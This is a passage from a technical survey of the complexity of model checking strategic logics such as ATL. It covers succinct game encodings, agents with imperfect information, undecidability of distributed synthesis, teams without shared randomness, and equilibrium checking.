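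Reachability, the problem of deciding whether a path leads from vertex s to vertex t, shows how much harder a problem can become when a circuit describes the graph. For an explicit graph, it is complete for NL, the class of problems that a machine can solve with logarithmic memory if it may guess. The machine guesses the path one vertex at a time and remembers only the current vertex and the number of steps so far. For a graph described by a circuit, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which lecture notes from UMass prove in two steps.

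Polynomial memory is enough because the name of a vertex has only n bits. An algorithm can avoid guessing by using Walter Savitch's method. To decide whether a path of length at most 2ⁱ leads from u to v, the method tries every vertex as a midpoint and checks the two halves, each of length at most 2ⁱ⁻¹, one after the other in the same memory. The recursion is n levels deep and each level stores a few names, so the method needs on the order of n² bits of memory.

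The hardness proof starts with any machine that has polynomial memory and makes each of its possible snapshots a vertex. A snapshot consists of the machine's internal state, head position and memory contents, so its name has polynomial length. One step changes the snapshot in only one place, so a small circuit can check whether one snapshot follows another. The machine accepts its input exactly when a path leads from the starting snapshot to the accepting one.

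Later researchers turned such cases into general theorems. *Succinct Encodings of Graph Isomorphism* (Das, Scharpfenecker and Torán, 2015) summarises them: if a problem is complete for a class under sufficiently weak reductions, its circuit version is complete for the class one exponential higher. Each output bit of the reduction must depend on only a few input bits, so that a small circuit can carry out the reduction on a graph too large to write down. NP-complete problems such as finding a large clique thus become NEXPTIME-complete. Two-player reachability games are P-complete when the graph is explicit, so one would expect EXPTIME for their compact versions.

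Two facts limit what these theorems show. First, as Gupta, Huang and colleagues point out in *The Computational Complexity of Factored Graphs*, the difficulty grows only relative to the smaller input, and the underlying problem has not necessarily become harder. A computer can solve the twenty-agent dock by writing out 23 million rows, whether its input was the table or the circuit. Second, with a hundred agents the table would need about 1.3 × 10³² rows, so nobody could have supplied the game in that form.

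The jump also depends on what the description language can express. Das and colleagues consider graphs whose edges satisfy a formula that is an OR of ANDs. Each AND fixes some bits of the first vertex's name and some bits of the second's, so it contributes all edges from one set of vertices to another. An algorithm can then follow a path from one AND to the next, checking only that the bits the one fixes in its second vertex do not contradict the bits the next fixes in its first. The formula has no more ANDs than symbols, so reachability remains NL-complete. If the formula is an AND of ORs, reachability is again PSPACE-complete.

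### Listed states with formulas for the transitions

Some game formats lie between the explicit table and the fully compact description, and Bulling, Dix and Jamroga organise their survey, *Model Checking Logics of Strategic Ability*, by this distinction. In an *implicit concurrent game structure*, the input still lists all states, but it replaces each state's rows of the table with an ordered list of pairs. Each pair consists of a formula about the agents' choices and a next state. The first true formula determines the next state, and the last formula is always true, so some transition always applies.

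For *free* in the twenty-agent dock, the list could run as follows:

1. If all agents wait, the next state is *free*.
2. If agent 1 goes and the others wait, the next state is *served 1*, and likewise for each other agent.
3. Otherwise, the next state is *clash*.

These are 21 formulas with twenty conditions each, plus the final "otherwise". They replace more than a million rows.

Each round of the backward search for ATL computes Pre(A, R), the set of states from which coalition A can force the next state into R. This takes polynomial time when the game is given as an explicit table, because the table lists every combination of choices. When the game is given by formulas, the search checks for each state whether A has a choice that leads into R for all choices of the others, and both A and the others have exponentially many combinations of choices. Questions of the form "is there a short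 x such that, for all short y, an easily checked condition holds?" make up the class Σ₂P, and NP is the special case without y.

Deciding whether a coalition can force a result in one step is Σ₂P-complete in this format. For the lower bound, Laroussinie and colleagues use a three-state game by Wojciech Jamroga and Jürgen Dix. The game is built from a formula φ with variables x₁ to xₙ and y₁ to yₙ. Each variable belongs to an agent that sets it to true or false. From the initial state, play moves to *win* if the chosen values satisfy φ and to *lose* otherwise. The x-agents can force *win* exactly when some setting of the x-variables makes φ true for all settings of the y-variables. With one agent on each side and the formula "x equals y", this is the heads-or-tails game.

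The complexity of full ATL took longer to settle. Jamroga and Dix had concluded in 2005 that it was Σ₂P-complete as well, and this claim still appears in *No big deal* (Dyrkolbotn, Kaźmierczak and colleagues, 2012). Laroussinie and colleagues found that the earlier algorithm handled negation incorrectly, because it relied on the assumption that if a coalition cannot force an outcome, the other agents can force the opposite. Heads-or-tails is a counterexample. The coalition's inability implies only that the others have a suitable reply to each of its choices, and they may need to know the choice to find the reply.

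The three-state game also shows that full ATL is not in Σ₂P, under a standard assumption. If X is the coalition of x-agents, the formula "not ⟨⟨X⟩⟩ next not *win*" states that for every setting of the x-variables, some setting of the y-variables makes φ true. Deciding such statements is complete for Π₂P, the class that contains the complement of every Σ₂P problem. If full ATL were in Σ₂P, the two classes would be equal, which most complexity theorists do not expect. The Σ₂P result does hold for formulas that do not negate coalition statements.

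The correct class for full ATL is Δ₃P, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time if it can get immediate answers to Σ₂P questions. Membership follows from the backward search. The input lists the states, so a set R can grow or shrink at most as many times as there are states, and each round requires one Σ₂P question per state. The twenty-agent dock has 22 states, so each coalition operator needs at most 22 × 22 = 484 questions.

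To prove that ATL is also hard for Δ₃P, Laroussinie and colleagues reduce from a chain of questions in which each may depend on the answers to earlier ones. Let z₁ be the truth value of "some setting of X₁ makes φ₁ true for all settings of Y₁". Then z₂ is defined in the same way from a formula φ₂ that may also mention z₁, and so on up to zₘ. The value of zₘ is the answer. In the corresponding game, the coalition chooses the X-variables and announces a value for every earlier z. An agent outside the coalition either has the current formula evaluated or challenges one announcement.

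If the outsider challenges the announcement that zⱼ is true, play moves to the game for zⱼ, which the coalition must then win. If it challenges the announcement that zⱼ is false, play moves to a state where the ATL formula requires that the coalition *cannot* win that game. This requirement puts a negated coalition statement inside another coalition statement, the combination that the Σ₂P algorithm mishandled. The coalition's strategy has to succeed against every challenge, so any incorrect announcement makes it fail.

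### Actions as sets of states

The first papers on ATL used another format, the *alternating transition system*, in which each action is a set of possible next states. All agents choose their actions simultaneously, and the system moves to the state that the chosen sets have in common. The modeller must ensure that there is always exactly one such state.

For two agents at the dock, the actions in *free* look like this.

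| Agent | go | wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {served 1, clash} | {free, served 2} |
| 2 | {served 2, clash} | {free, served 1} |

If agent 1 goes and agent 2 waits, the only common state is *served 1*. Each of the other three combinations also has exactly one common state.

With three agents, this encoding fails. Agent 1 must now include *clash* even when it waits, because the other two might both go. But if only agent 1 goes, all three sets contain both *served 1* and *clash*. One remedy is to split *clash* into one state for each pair of agents, recording which two were the lowest-numbered to go. Each agent can then exclude the pairs that conflict with its own action. Twenty agents form 190 such pairs, so the game has 211 states instead of 22. That is still far smaller than the table, but the format now requires many states for what was a single state.

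In return, coalition questions become easier. Once the members of A have picked their sets, an algorithm can go through the states that these sets have in common. Such a state is a possible outcome if each of the other agents, taken separately, has an action that includes it. The algorithm therefore has to search only for A's choice, not through combinations of the others' actions. Deciding whether A can force a result in one step is NP-complete, and checking full ATL is complete for Δ₂P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time given immediate answers to NP questions.

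Laroussinie and colleagues also give translations between the formats. Turning an alternating transition system into an implicit structure takes quadratic time, while the known translation in the other direction takes exponential time. A polynomial-time translation from implicit structures to alternating transition systems would put checking ATL on implicit structures in Δ₂P, which would make the classes Δ₂P and Δ₃P equal.

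Some games can be described compactly because their agents are interchangeable. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues assign agents to roles and let the next state depend only on how many agents in each role choose each action. In one example, n trains vote on which of them may request entry to a tunnel. Six trains can vote in 6⁶ = 46,656 ways, but there are only 462 possible vote counts. Checking ATL formulas still takes time polynomial in the size of this smaller table, and if the numbers of roles and actions stay fixed, the table grows only polynomially with the number of agents. However, the system cannot distinguish agents in the same role. At the dock, 21 rows would be enough for *free*, but only if it does not matter which agent the dock serves.

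### Programs instead of states

All these formats list the states, and a system with n true-or-false variables can have 2ⁿ of them. Practical model checkers therefore take input that is closer to a program. *On the Complexity of Practical ATL Model Checking* (van der Hoek, Lomuscio and Wooldridge, 2006) analysed one small language of this kind, *simple reactive modules*, which is a subset of the input language of Mocha, a model checker for ATL.

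Each agent is a module that controls some variables. Each command in a module consists of a condition, called a guard, and a list of assignments. In every round, all modules act simultaneously, and each picks one command whose guard is true and carries it out. If no guard is true, the module's variables keep their values. The two-agent dock can be written with one module for each agent and one for the dock (agent 2's module is like agent 1's).

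```
module agent1 controls go1
init
  [] true -> go1' := false
update
  [] true -> go1' := true
  [] true -> go1' := false

module dock controls served1, served2, clash
init
  [] true -> served1' := false; served2' := false; clash' := false
update
  [] not (served1 or served2 or clash) ->
       served1' := go1 and not go2;
       served2' := go2 and not go1;
       clash'   := go1 and go2
```

A prime marks the value of a variable in the next round. Agent 1 can always choose between two commands, whereas the dock never has more than one available. Once the dock has served somebody or a clash has occurred, its guard is false and nothing changes any more. The dock reads the agents' choices one round after they make them, so each state includes both the situation at the dock and the latest joint action. For twenty agents, 21 modules with 41 variables describe a game with 23,068,672 reachable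 states. The original table has the same number of rows, because each row is also a combination of a dock state and a joint action.

ATL model checking over simple reactive modules is EXPTIME-complete. An exponential-time algorithm can write out the whole game and run the backward search on it. For the lower bound, van der Hoek and colleagues use a game called PEEK-G4. Two players take turns, each changing one of its own true-or-false variables or passing, and a player wins if its move makes a given formula true. Deciding whether player 2 has a winning strategy is EXPTIME-complete. There are exponentially many positions, and a win may take exponentially many moves. More generally, alternating machines with polynomial memory solve exactly the problems in EXPTIME.

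The translation into modules is direct. One module flips a variable *turn* in every round. Each player is a module with two commands for each of its variables, which set it to true or to false and are available only on that player's turn, and one command that does nothing. Player 2 has a winning strategy exactly when this formula is true:

⟨⟨2⟩⟩ (not φ until (φ and *turn*))

The variable *turn* is true when player 1 is about to move, so the formula requires φ to become true for the first time directly after a move by player 2.

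This reduction needs only three modules, and every command in the players' modules changes at most one variable, so the hardness comes from the number of states. In the two intermediate formats, it comes from the number of agents, and ATL is polynomial again if that number is fixed. Even if P equalled NP, ATL over reactive modules would have no polynomial-time algorithm. ATL on implicit structures would have one, because Σ₂P, Δ₂P and Δ₃P would all equal P.

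Checking a formula is easier when it can refer to only a limited number of future steps. *Coalition Logic* is the part of ATL in which "next" is the only temporal operator, so a formula with five nested coalition statements concerns at most five steps. Van der Hoek and colleagues show that checking such formulas over reactive modules is PSPACE-complete. Their algorithm tries each combination of the coalition's commands against all possible replies and calls itself on each resulting state, reusing its memory. To prove hardness, they have two modules take turns setting the variables of a formula such as "there is an x₁ such that for all x₂ there is an x₃ …". Deciding whether such a formula is true is the standard PSPACE-complete problem. Formulas with no coalition statements describe only the initial states, and checking them is coNP-complete.

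A single coalition step from a known state still has the form "there is a choice such that for all replies", so checking a formula without nesting remains in Σ₂P. Nesting raises the complexity more here than in an implicit structure because the states are not listed. When they are listed, an algorithm can solve the inner formula once for every state and store the answers, but with exponentially many states it lacks the space and must recompute each answer when needed.

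Van der Hoek and colleagues found it striking that these are also the complexities of deciding whether a formula is true in any game at all. Model checking had seemed much easier than such theorem proving on explicit games, but the two are equally hard in the worst case on the input that tools read.

By contrast, Laroussinie and colleagues show that model checking ATL* remains 2EXPTIME-complete for implicit structures and alternating transition systems, because a doubly exponential algorithm can enumerate all joint actions within its time bound. The same holds for reactive modules, since writing out their states makes the model only exponentially larger, which keeps the running time doubly exponential.

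The table gives the results for ATL when every agent sees the whole state. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) still starts from the two results on reactive modules to study compact games with hidden information, where the complexity is often higher.

| Format | What the input contains | One coalition step from a given state | Full ATL |
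|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit table | All states and all joint actions | In P | P-complete |
| Alternating transition system | All states, and each agent's actions as sets of states | NP-complete | Δ₂P-complete |
| Implicit concurrent game structure | All states, with formulas for the transitions | Σ₂P-complete | Δ₃P-complete |
| Simple reactive modules | Variables and guarded commands | Σ₂P-complete (nested steps: PSPACE-complete) | EXPTIME-complete |

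## Agents with limited information, 1990 to 2026

In the games described so far, each agent sees the whole state of the system. In practice, a warehouse robot sees only what its sensors cover, and a bidding program doesn't see the other bidders' budgets. Researchers model this by giving each agent an *observation* of every state. If two states have the same observation, the agent cannot tell them apart. Its strategy must therefore be *uniform*, meaning that it chooses the same action after any two histories that produced the same sequence of observations.

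A single agent with limited information can play against an opponent by keeping a list of the states the system might be in and updating it after each observation. The agent is then in effect playing a full-information game whose positions are these lists. A game with m states has up to 2ᵐ such lists. John Reif proved that deciding whether such an agent can force a reachability goal is EXPTIME-complete, while the same question with full information is in P (recounted in *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information*, Berthon, Maubert and colleagues, 2020).

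These lists are no longer enough when two agents are on the same side. Each agent has to act on its own observations, but its best action may depend on what the other agent has seen, what the other agent thinks the first has seen, and so on without limit.

### Two components with separate inputs

Pnueli and Rosner (1990), in *Distributed reactive systems are hard to synthesize*, extended Church's problem to systems with several components. The input is an *architecture*, which lists the components and the channels between them, and a temporal specification for the whole system. The problem, called *distributed synthesis*, is to decide whether there are programs, one for each component, that together satisfy the specification whatever the environment does. Pnueli and Rosner proved that no algorithm solves it in general.

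Two components that cannot communicate are enough for the proof. Each has its own input channel and its own output channel. The proof uses a Turing machine, the standard model of a computer with unlimited memory, because no algorithm can decide whether such a machine ever halts. On each input channel, the environment sends *wait* for some number of steps and then *start* forever. A component must stay silent until its *start* arrives and then write out a snapshot of the machine, symbol by symbol. The specification adds three rules:

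- A component that receives *start* immediately writes the machine's initial snapshot.
- If both components receive *start* at the same step, they write the same snapshot.
- If component 2 receives *start* one step after component 1, it writes the snapshot that comes directly after component 1's in a run of the machine.

Suppose component 1 has waited five steps. Component 2 may be starting at the same moment or one step later, and component 1 cannot tell which, so it needs one snapshot that is right in both cases. After no delay, component 1 writes the initial snapshot. The third rule then requires component 2 to write the next snapshot after a delay of one step, and the second rule requires component 1 to write the same one after that delay. Repeating this argument shows that both components must write the machine's i-th snapshot after a delay of i steps. They can do so for every i exactly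 when the machine runs forever, so an algorithm for distributed synthesis would also decide whether machines halt.

A short formula can compare snapshots of any length, because the two outputs appear side by side and can be checked a few symbols at a time. The proof would fail if a single component saw both inputs, because that component would know both delays. Whenever the delays differed by one, it could write any snapshot and its successor without working through the machine's run.

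The specification compares the outputs of two components that cannot communicate. If every condition concerns only one component's own inputs and outputs, the problem for these two components becomes decidable, because it splits into two separate instances of Church's problem. Adding a third component that reads both outputs makes the problem undecidable again, because a condition on that component alone can compare the snapshots.

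### The same result for ATL

ATL model checking is also undecidable if agents have limited observations and remember everything they have seen. Alur and colleagues announced this result based on unpublished work by Mihalis Yannakakis, and later papers repeated it for years without a proof. Dima and Ţiplea published the first proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011). For any Turing machine, they construct a three-agent game in which the formula ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ always *ok* is true exactly when the machine never halts.

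At the start of the game, agent 3 moves along the machine's tape and stops either at a cell or at a separator between two cells. The rest of the run tracks what happens at that position. Agents 1 and 2 each observe a single bit, so agent 1 cannot tell the run for a cell from the run for the separator to its right, and agent 2 cannot tell the run for a separator from the run for the next cell.

Suppose the machine's head is at cell 5 and has to move right. In the run for cell 5, agent 1 must announce this move to keep *ok* true. Agent 1 cannot tell this run from the run for the separator to the right of cell 5, so it must make the same announcement there. That announcement changes the separator's state, and agent 2 must then repeat it. Agent 2 cannot tell the separator's run from the run for cell 6, so it also makes the announcement at cell 6, whose state then records that the head has arrived.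 For moves to the left, the agents swap roles. Each run covers only one position, but because the agents cannot tell certain neighbouring runs apart, their announcements must be consistent along the whole tape. If the machine halts, no action keeps *ok* true at the head's position.

In distributed synthesis, the specification described the machine. Here the transition table describes it and the formula is the same for every machine, so limiting designers to simple objectives would not remove the undecidability. The strategies that the agents need are also fairly simple to compute, so Dima and Ţiplea conclude that the undecidability comes mainly from what the agents cannot see.

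### Restrictions that make the problem decidable

The undecidability proof for two components fails if one of them sees everything that the other sees. In general, distributed synthesis is decidable for an architecture exactly when the architecture contains no *information fork*, which is a pair of components that each have access to some outside input the other cannot read. Finkbeiner and Sven Schewe proved this criterion before Ehlers and Finkbeiner (2017) stated it in *Symmetric Synthesis*.

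A pipeline, in which each component reads only the output of the one before, has no fork. Every component could work out its successor's input from its own, so their information is ordered. The algorithm starts with an automaton for all acceptable behaviours of the whole pipeline. It then removes the first component by computing which behaviours of the remaining components would be acceptable with some choice of first component. It repeats this until only the last component remains, then checks whether any behaviour is left. Each removal can make the automaton exponentially larger, so the running time is a tower of exponentials whose height grows with the length of the pipeline. Pnueli and Rosner proved that no tower of fixed height is enough for all pipelines. *Synthesizing distributed systems* extends the decidability result to branching specifications, which can also require that certain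 runs remain possible.

Requiring all components to run the same program doesn't make synthesis easier in general. Ehlers and Finkbeiner show that synthesizing such a program is EXPTIME-complete in the number of components if all components see all inputs, each component from its own position in a ring. If some inputs are hidden, the requirement can make synthesis undecidable even for architectures where it would otherwise be decidable.

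Ordered information also makes some coalition questions decidable. *Decidability results for ATL\* with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) proves a general theorem that carries decidability over from classes of games, such as those with ordered observations, to ATL\*. The 2020 paper goes further and covers strategy logic, whose formulas name individual strategies and can express "there is a strategy x such that for every strategy y …". Each strategy in a formula has its own observations. Model checking is decidable if strategies that appear deeper in the formula always observe at least as much as those further out. The problem is then complete for (k + 1)-fold exponential time, where k measures how many automaton operations that can enlarge the automaton exponentially the formula requires.

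*Hierarchical Information and the Synthesis of Distributed Strategies* (2015) finds larger decidable classes of games, in which agents can swap places in the order during play or the order sometimes lapses. Allowing such changes adds little when communication channels are fixed, because an architecture without a fork is essentially a pipeline. *Distributed LTL Synthesis under Arbitrary Message Adversaries* (2026) points out that many real distributed systems have no fixed order, since components communicate only sporadically and messages get lost.

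Another restriction is to make every action public, which rules out private communication. Agents may start with different information, as poker players do after the deal, but everything they learn afterwards is common to all. Model checking is then decidable without any order among the agents. However, *Distributed Asynchronous Games with Causal Memory are Undecidable* (2021) shows that the problem is still undecidable for components that run at their own pace, even if they exchange their entire histories each time they synchronise.

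The third option is to limit memory. Only finitely many transducers have at most b internal states, so an algorithm can check every combination. In *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems*, Berthon, Katoen and colleagues (2026) show that transducers with b states can do strictly more than strategies that recall the last b states of the system. For example, two internal states are enough to record whether an alarm has ever sounded, while a strategy that recalls only a fixed number of past states eventually loses this information. They study a probabilistic version of ATL in which the coalition uses deterministic strategies of bounded size. Model checking is in Σ₂P, even if each transition probability may differ slightly from its estimate.

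A designer who doesn't know how much memory to allow can keep increasing b. *Distributed Synthesis for Parameterized Temporal Logics* (2017) describes such a method, *bounded synthesis*, which turns the search for an implementation of a given size into a system of constraints. It finds a finite-state solution if one exists but may run forever otherwise. No algorithm can compute from the input a value of b at which it is always safe to stop, because trying all strategies up to that size would then solve an undecidable problem.

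### Strategies without memory

Much of the work on tools considers only strategies that use no memory. A *uniform memoryless strategy* assigns an action to each state, and the same action to states that look alike to the agent. Such a strategy is a finite list, so every question about what a coalition can force becomes decidable. According to Malvone, model checking on an explicit table is Δ₂P-complete for ATL and PSPACE-complete for ATL* and strategy logic.

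ATL is harder here than with full information because the backward search no longer works. That search picks a good action for each state separately, so it may pick different actions for two states that look alike to the agent. A uniform strategy must pick the same action in both, and a small game shows that finding one is NP-hard. Take a logical formula that is an AND of conditions, such as "x₁ or not x₂". An opponent picks a condition. The agent sees the condition and picks a variable that appears in it. In the next state the agent sees only the variable and sets it to true or false, and it wins if this value makes the condition true. Because the agent has forgotten the condition, it must give each variable the same value every time that variable comes up. The agent therefore has a winning strategy exactly when some assignment satisfies the whole formula.

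Limited observation also makes it ambiguous to say that an agent can force an outcome. Suppose a robot has to fetch a parcel from one of two lockers. The parcel is in the left locker in one state and the right locker in the other, and the robot cannot tell the two states apart. The robot wins if it opens the correct locker, but opening the wrong one sets off an alarm that ends the run.

| Actual state | Open left | Open right | Objective ability | Subjective ability |
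|---|---|---|---|---|
| parcel left | wins | loses | yes | no |
| parcel right | loses | wins | yes | no |

The robot has *objective ability* if some uniform strategy works from the actual state. It has objective ability in both states, because "open left" works in the first and "open right" works in the second. *Subjective ability* requires one uniform strategy that works from every state the robot considers possible. The robot lacks this because neither action works in both states. It could know that it has a winning strategy without knowing which one. A coalition has subjective ability if its members have uniform strategies that together work from every state that at least one member considers possible.

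Objective ability is enough if the designer chooses the robot's strategy and knows where the parcel is, because the designer can then install the right program. If the robot has to choose for itself, it needs subjective ability.

A negative answer for memoryless strategies can also be misleading, because a strategy with memory may still win. Suppose that opening the wrong locker does nothing and the robot may try again. A memoryless robot opens the same locker forever, so it still lacks subjective ability, but a transducer with two internal states can alternate between the lockers and win whichever locker is correct.

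### Compact systems with hidden information

In October 2026, He and colleagues determined how much harder these memoryless questions become when the input is compact. In their format, true-or-false variables describe the environment and each agent's private state. An agent sees its own variables and some of the environment's. Formulas define the initial states, the available actions and the transitions. The table shows their results alongside those for explicit input. Each problem is complete for the class shown unless marked otherwise.

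| Question | Explicit input | Compact input |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic strategy logic | PSPACE | AEXP(poly) |
| ATL*, objective or subjective | PSPACE | P^NEXP |
| ATL, objective or subjective | Δ₂P | P^NEXP |
| Coalition Logic ("next" only), objective | in P | PSPACE |
| Coalition Logic ("next" only), subjective | NP-hard and in Δ₂P | P^NEXP |

*Epistemic strategy logic* is strategy logic with additional operators for what agents know. In a version with *partial binding*, a formula may assign strategies to some agents and leave the others free. Expressing ATL requires partial binding because only the coalition in ATL has to use uniform memoryless strategies, whereas ordinary strategy logic would impose the same limits on the coalition's opponents. Partial binding does not change the complexity.

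The class AEXP(poly) corresponds to a game in which two players take turns writing messages and an algorithm then checks them. One player wants the algorithm to accept and the other wants it to reject. If the number of turns, the length of the messages and the running time of the algorithm are all polynomial, the problems of deciding who can win make up PSPACE. AEXP(poly) allows exponentially long messages and exponential running time, but still only polynomially many turns. It lies between NEXPTIME and 2EXPTIME.

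Model checking for epistemic strategy logic is in this class because the messages can be strategies. A compact system may have exponentially many states, so a memoryless strategy may be an exponentially long list. The player who wants the formula to be true writes a strategy for each "there is" in the formula, and the other player writes one for each "for every". The formula's length limits the number of turns.

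The hardness proof uses the fact that a strategy can encode a Boolean function, which takes several true-or-false inputs and returns true or false. He and colleagues start from formulas that quantify over such functions, for example "there is a function f such that, for all y₁ and y₂, f(y₁) equals not y₁". Each function and each variable becomes an agent, and a play has two rounds:

1. The agent for each variable chooses true or false, and the system stores its choice.
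2. The agent for each function observes the stored values of that function's inputs, and nothing about the other variables, and then chooses true or false.

The system then checks whether these choices satisfy the formula. A strategy for f's agent must specify a choice for every combination of values the agent can observe, so it is a truth table for f. With thirty inputs, this table has more than a billion rows, although the game's description stays short. Uniformity ensures that f depends only on its own inputs. In the example, f's agent sees only y₁ and can always return its opposite. If the formula instead required f(y₁) to equal y₂, no strategy would work, because the agent cannot see y₂.

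ATL requires less computation because its formulas don't allow long alternations of strategies within a single objective. P^NEXP is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time if it gets immediate answers to NEXPTIME questions. It lies between NEXPTIME and AEXP(poly).

The algorithm for ATL and ATL* first writes out the whole system, which takes exponential time. It then evaluates coalition operators from the innermost outwards. For each operator, it builds an automaton that accepts the runs that violate the objective, and uses an NP query for each state to determine whether the coalition has uniform memoryless strategies under which no run from that state violates the objective. The problem is in NP relative to the size of the written-out system because the strategies can be given as a list of actions and checked efficiently. The queries for different states are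 independent, so the algorithm can make them in parallel and needs only one round per coalition operator.

A polynomial-time algorithm cannot make exponentially many queries one by one, but it can count the yes-answers. Checking whether at least m queries in a round have the answer yes is a NEXPTIME problem, since a proof can list m of them with a proof for each. Binary search finds the exact number in polynomially many steps. Given this number, any proof that lists that many yes-answers also shows that all the other answers are no, which determines the queries of the next round. With polynomially many rounds, the whole procedure is therefore in P^NEXP. If every query depended on the previous answer, there could be exponentially many rounds and this method would fail.

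For the matching lower bound, He and colleagues use a chain of dependent questions, much like the one Laroussinie and colleagues used for implicit structures. They take a formula with variables x₁ to x_w and functions as above, and look for its largest satisfying assignment in dictionary order, counting true as larger than false. In this assignment, x₁ is true if some satisfying assignment makes it true, x₂ is true if some satisfying assignment with that value of x₁ makes it true, and so on. Deciding whether x_w is true in the largest assignment is P^NEXP-complete. The coalition announces the earlier values and an opponent can challenge any of them, as in the game for implicit structures.

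This result corrects a 2015 paper by Xiaowei Huang, Qingliang Chen and Kaile Su, which concluded that compact ATL and ATL* with hidden information are NEXPTIME-complete. Both halves of their proof contain errors. The hardness proof uses an objective formula with a single "next", and checking such formulas takes only polynomial memory. The algorithm runs in exponential time with polynomially many alternations, which puts the problem in AEXP(poly) but does not show that it is in NEXPTIME. The old result is also doubtful because ATL formulas can be negated, so the problem could be NEXPTIME-complete only if NEXPTIME were closed under complement, which few theorists expect. Negation was also a reason to doubt the Σ₂P claim about implicit structures.

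The distinction between objective and subjective ability matters most in the last two rows of the table. For a single step from a known state, only the actions chosen in that state matter, and any choice there extends to a uniform strategy. Limited observation therefore makes no difference to objective Coalition Logic, which remains PSPACE-complete.

For subjective ability, even one step can require an exponentially long strategy. Suppose one member of the coalition sees none of the variables y₁ to yₙ, so it considers all 2ⁿ combinations of their values possible. The coalition's strategies must then work for every combination. If another member sees some of the variables, it can choose a different action for each combination it sees, so its strategy is again a truth table. A coalition with only one member needs just one action for all the states it considers possible, because they look the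 same to it.

### Teams that cannot share random choices

All these strategies are deterministic. If agents may randomise, there is a new kind of hidden information, because an agent may not see the outcome of its teammate's coin toss. *Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team* (Brice, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two robots that have to move an object past a sliding door. In each round, each robot pushes left or right while an opponent opens one side. The robots succeed if both push towards the open side, and try again if both push towards the closed side. If they push in different directions, the object breaks.

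If the robots can toss a shared coin that the opponent cannot see, they can use it to push both left or both right, with probability ½ each. They then never break the object, and they eventually succeed with probability 1. If they toss separate coins, they succeed with probability at most ⅓. Suppose that in a given round robot 1 pushes left with probability p and robot 2 with probability q. The opponent knows their strategies and opens the side on which they are less likely to agree, so they succeed in that round with probability at most √(pq(1−p)(1−q)). The object breaks with probability p(1−q) + q(1−p), which is at least twice that square root, so breakage is at least twice as likely as success in every round. Fair coins achieve exactly ⅓, since each round ends in success with probability ¼, breakage with probability ½ and another try with probability ¼.

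The result also depends on who must commit to a strategy first. If the opponent had to, both robots could keep pushing towards a side that the opponent sometimes opens, and they would succeed with probability 1 without randomizing.

Probabilistic versions of ATL usually treat a coalition as one player, which in effect gives its members a shared coin. Brice and colleagues found that some papers define these logics without a shared coin but then use one in their proofs, perhaps unintentionally. A designer who relies on such a result for separate machines could greatly overestimate what the machines can achieve.

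If a team of agents can reach a target with probability above some threshold t, it can do so with memoryless strategies. These strategies consist of one probability for each agent, state and action, so the threshold problem is to decide whether certain polynomial equations and inequalities have a solution in real numbers. Problems of this kind make up the class ∃ℝ (for *existential theory of the reals*), which lies between NP and PSPACE.

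If a state only leads back to itself, the obvious equation for its winning probability p is p = p, which p = 1 satisfies even though the team never reaches the target. Brice and colleagues avoid this by discounting, so that reaching the target after k steps is worth λᵏ for some λ below 1. The equation for the state's value v then becomes v = λv, so v is 0. They also found that memory can help against an opponent who has none, because the team can wait, learn how often the opponent chooses each action and then exploit those frequencies.

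The threshold problem is NP-hard even with two teammates, one opponent and three states. The proof turns the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a graph contains k vertices that are all connected to one another into a game. Each teammate names a number from 1 to k and a vertex that supposedly has this number, while the opponent picks two numbers to check. If the teammates did not name those numbers, they play another round. Otherwise, the team wins if the numbers are different and the vertices are connected, or if the numbers are equal and the vertices are the same. If the graph contains such a group, the teammates can agree on its numbering in advance and randomise only over the numbers, so they win with probability 1. If it does not, no strategy wins with probability above ¾.

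This reduction also shows that it is NP-hard to decide whether a team can win with probability 1. Luca de Alfaro and Marco Faella had already established that the problem is NP-complete. It is in NP because only the set of actions with positive probability matters, and a short proof can list these actions. With a shared coin, the problem is in P.

In some games, a team can win with probability as close to 1 as it likes, but not exactly 1. Brice, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness*, give the example of two robots trying to get through a guarded door. In each round, the guard watches one robot. A robot gets through if it goes alone and unwatched. If it goes alone but is watched, the robots can try again, but if both go at once, they get stuck and lose. Suppose each robot goes with a small probability ε. In each round, they get through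 with probability ε(1−ε) and get stuck with probability ε², so they eventually succeed with probability 1−ε. Making ε smaller improves their chances, but at ε = 0 neither robot moves, so they never get through.

Deciding whether a team can come arbitrarily close to certainty in this way is NP-complete as well. A proof needs to give only how fast each probability shrinks as ε goes to 0, for example like ε or ε², and not its exact value. If the team has to stay within a set of safe states forever, it can come arbitrarily close to certainty only when it can achieve certainty, and deciding this is in P. Together these results place model checking for the non-quantitative part of ATL with private randomness in P^NP (also called Δ₂P), and the problem is complete for that class.

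In the experiments of *Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team*, solving all the equations for the threshold problem at once could not handle even small games within ten minutes. A second method, which used a numerical optimiser to improve estimates of the winning probabilities state by state, handled the largest test games. Its estimates may get stuck below the true value, so it can confirm that a team exceeds a threshold but cannot rule it out. To check whether a team can win with probability 1, the experiments used a satisfiability solver, which handled games with over 97,000 transitions.

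## Deciding whether an equilibrium exists, 2008 to 2017

A guarantee against everything the other agents could do is useful when they are hostile or unknown. But it is too strict a requirement when they are programs with their own goals, because much of what they could do would defeat those goals. For example, agent 1 cannot force the dock to serve it, but the dock does serve it in some equilibria.

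Wooldridge, Gutierrez and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Verification: From Model Checking to Equilibrium Checking*, argue that such a system has no single specification by which to judge it. Each agent has its own, and an agent is correct if it pursues its goal rationally. For a system and a temporal property φ, they therefore ask:

- *E-Nash*: does φ hold in some Nash equilibrium?
- *A-Nash*: does φ hold in every Nash equilibrium?
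- *Non-Emptiness*: does the system have a Nash equilibrium at all?

Deciding whether a W-equilibrium exists is a case of E-Nash, where φ is the condition that exactly the agents in W win. An algorithm for E-Nash also answers A-Nash, because φ holds in every equilibrium exactly when "not φ" holds in none. A yes to A-Nash means little until one has also checked Non-Emptiness, because when a game has no equilibrium, as in the heads-or-tails game, the answer is yes for all properties, including contradictory ones.

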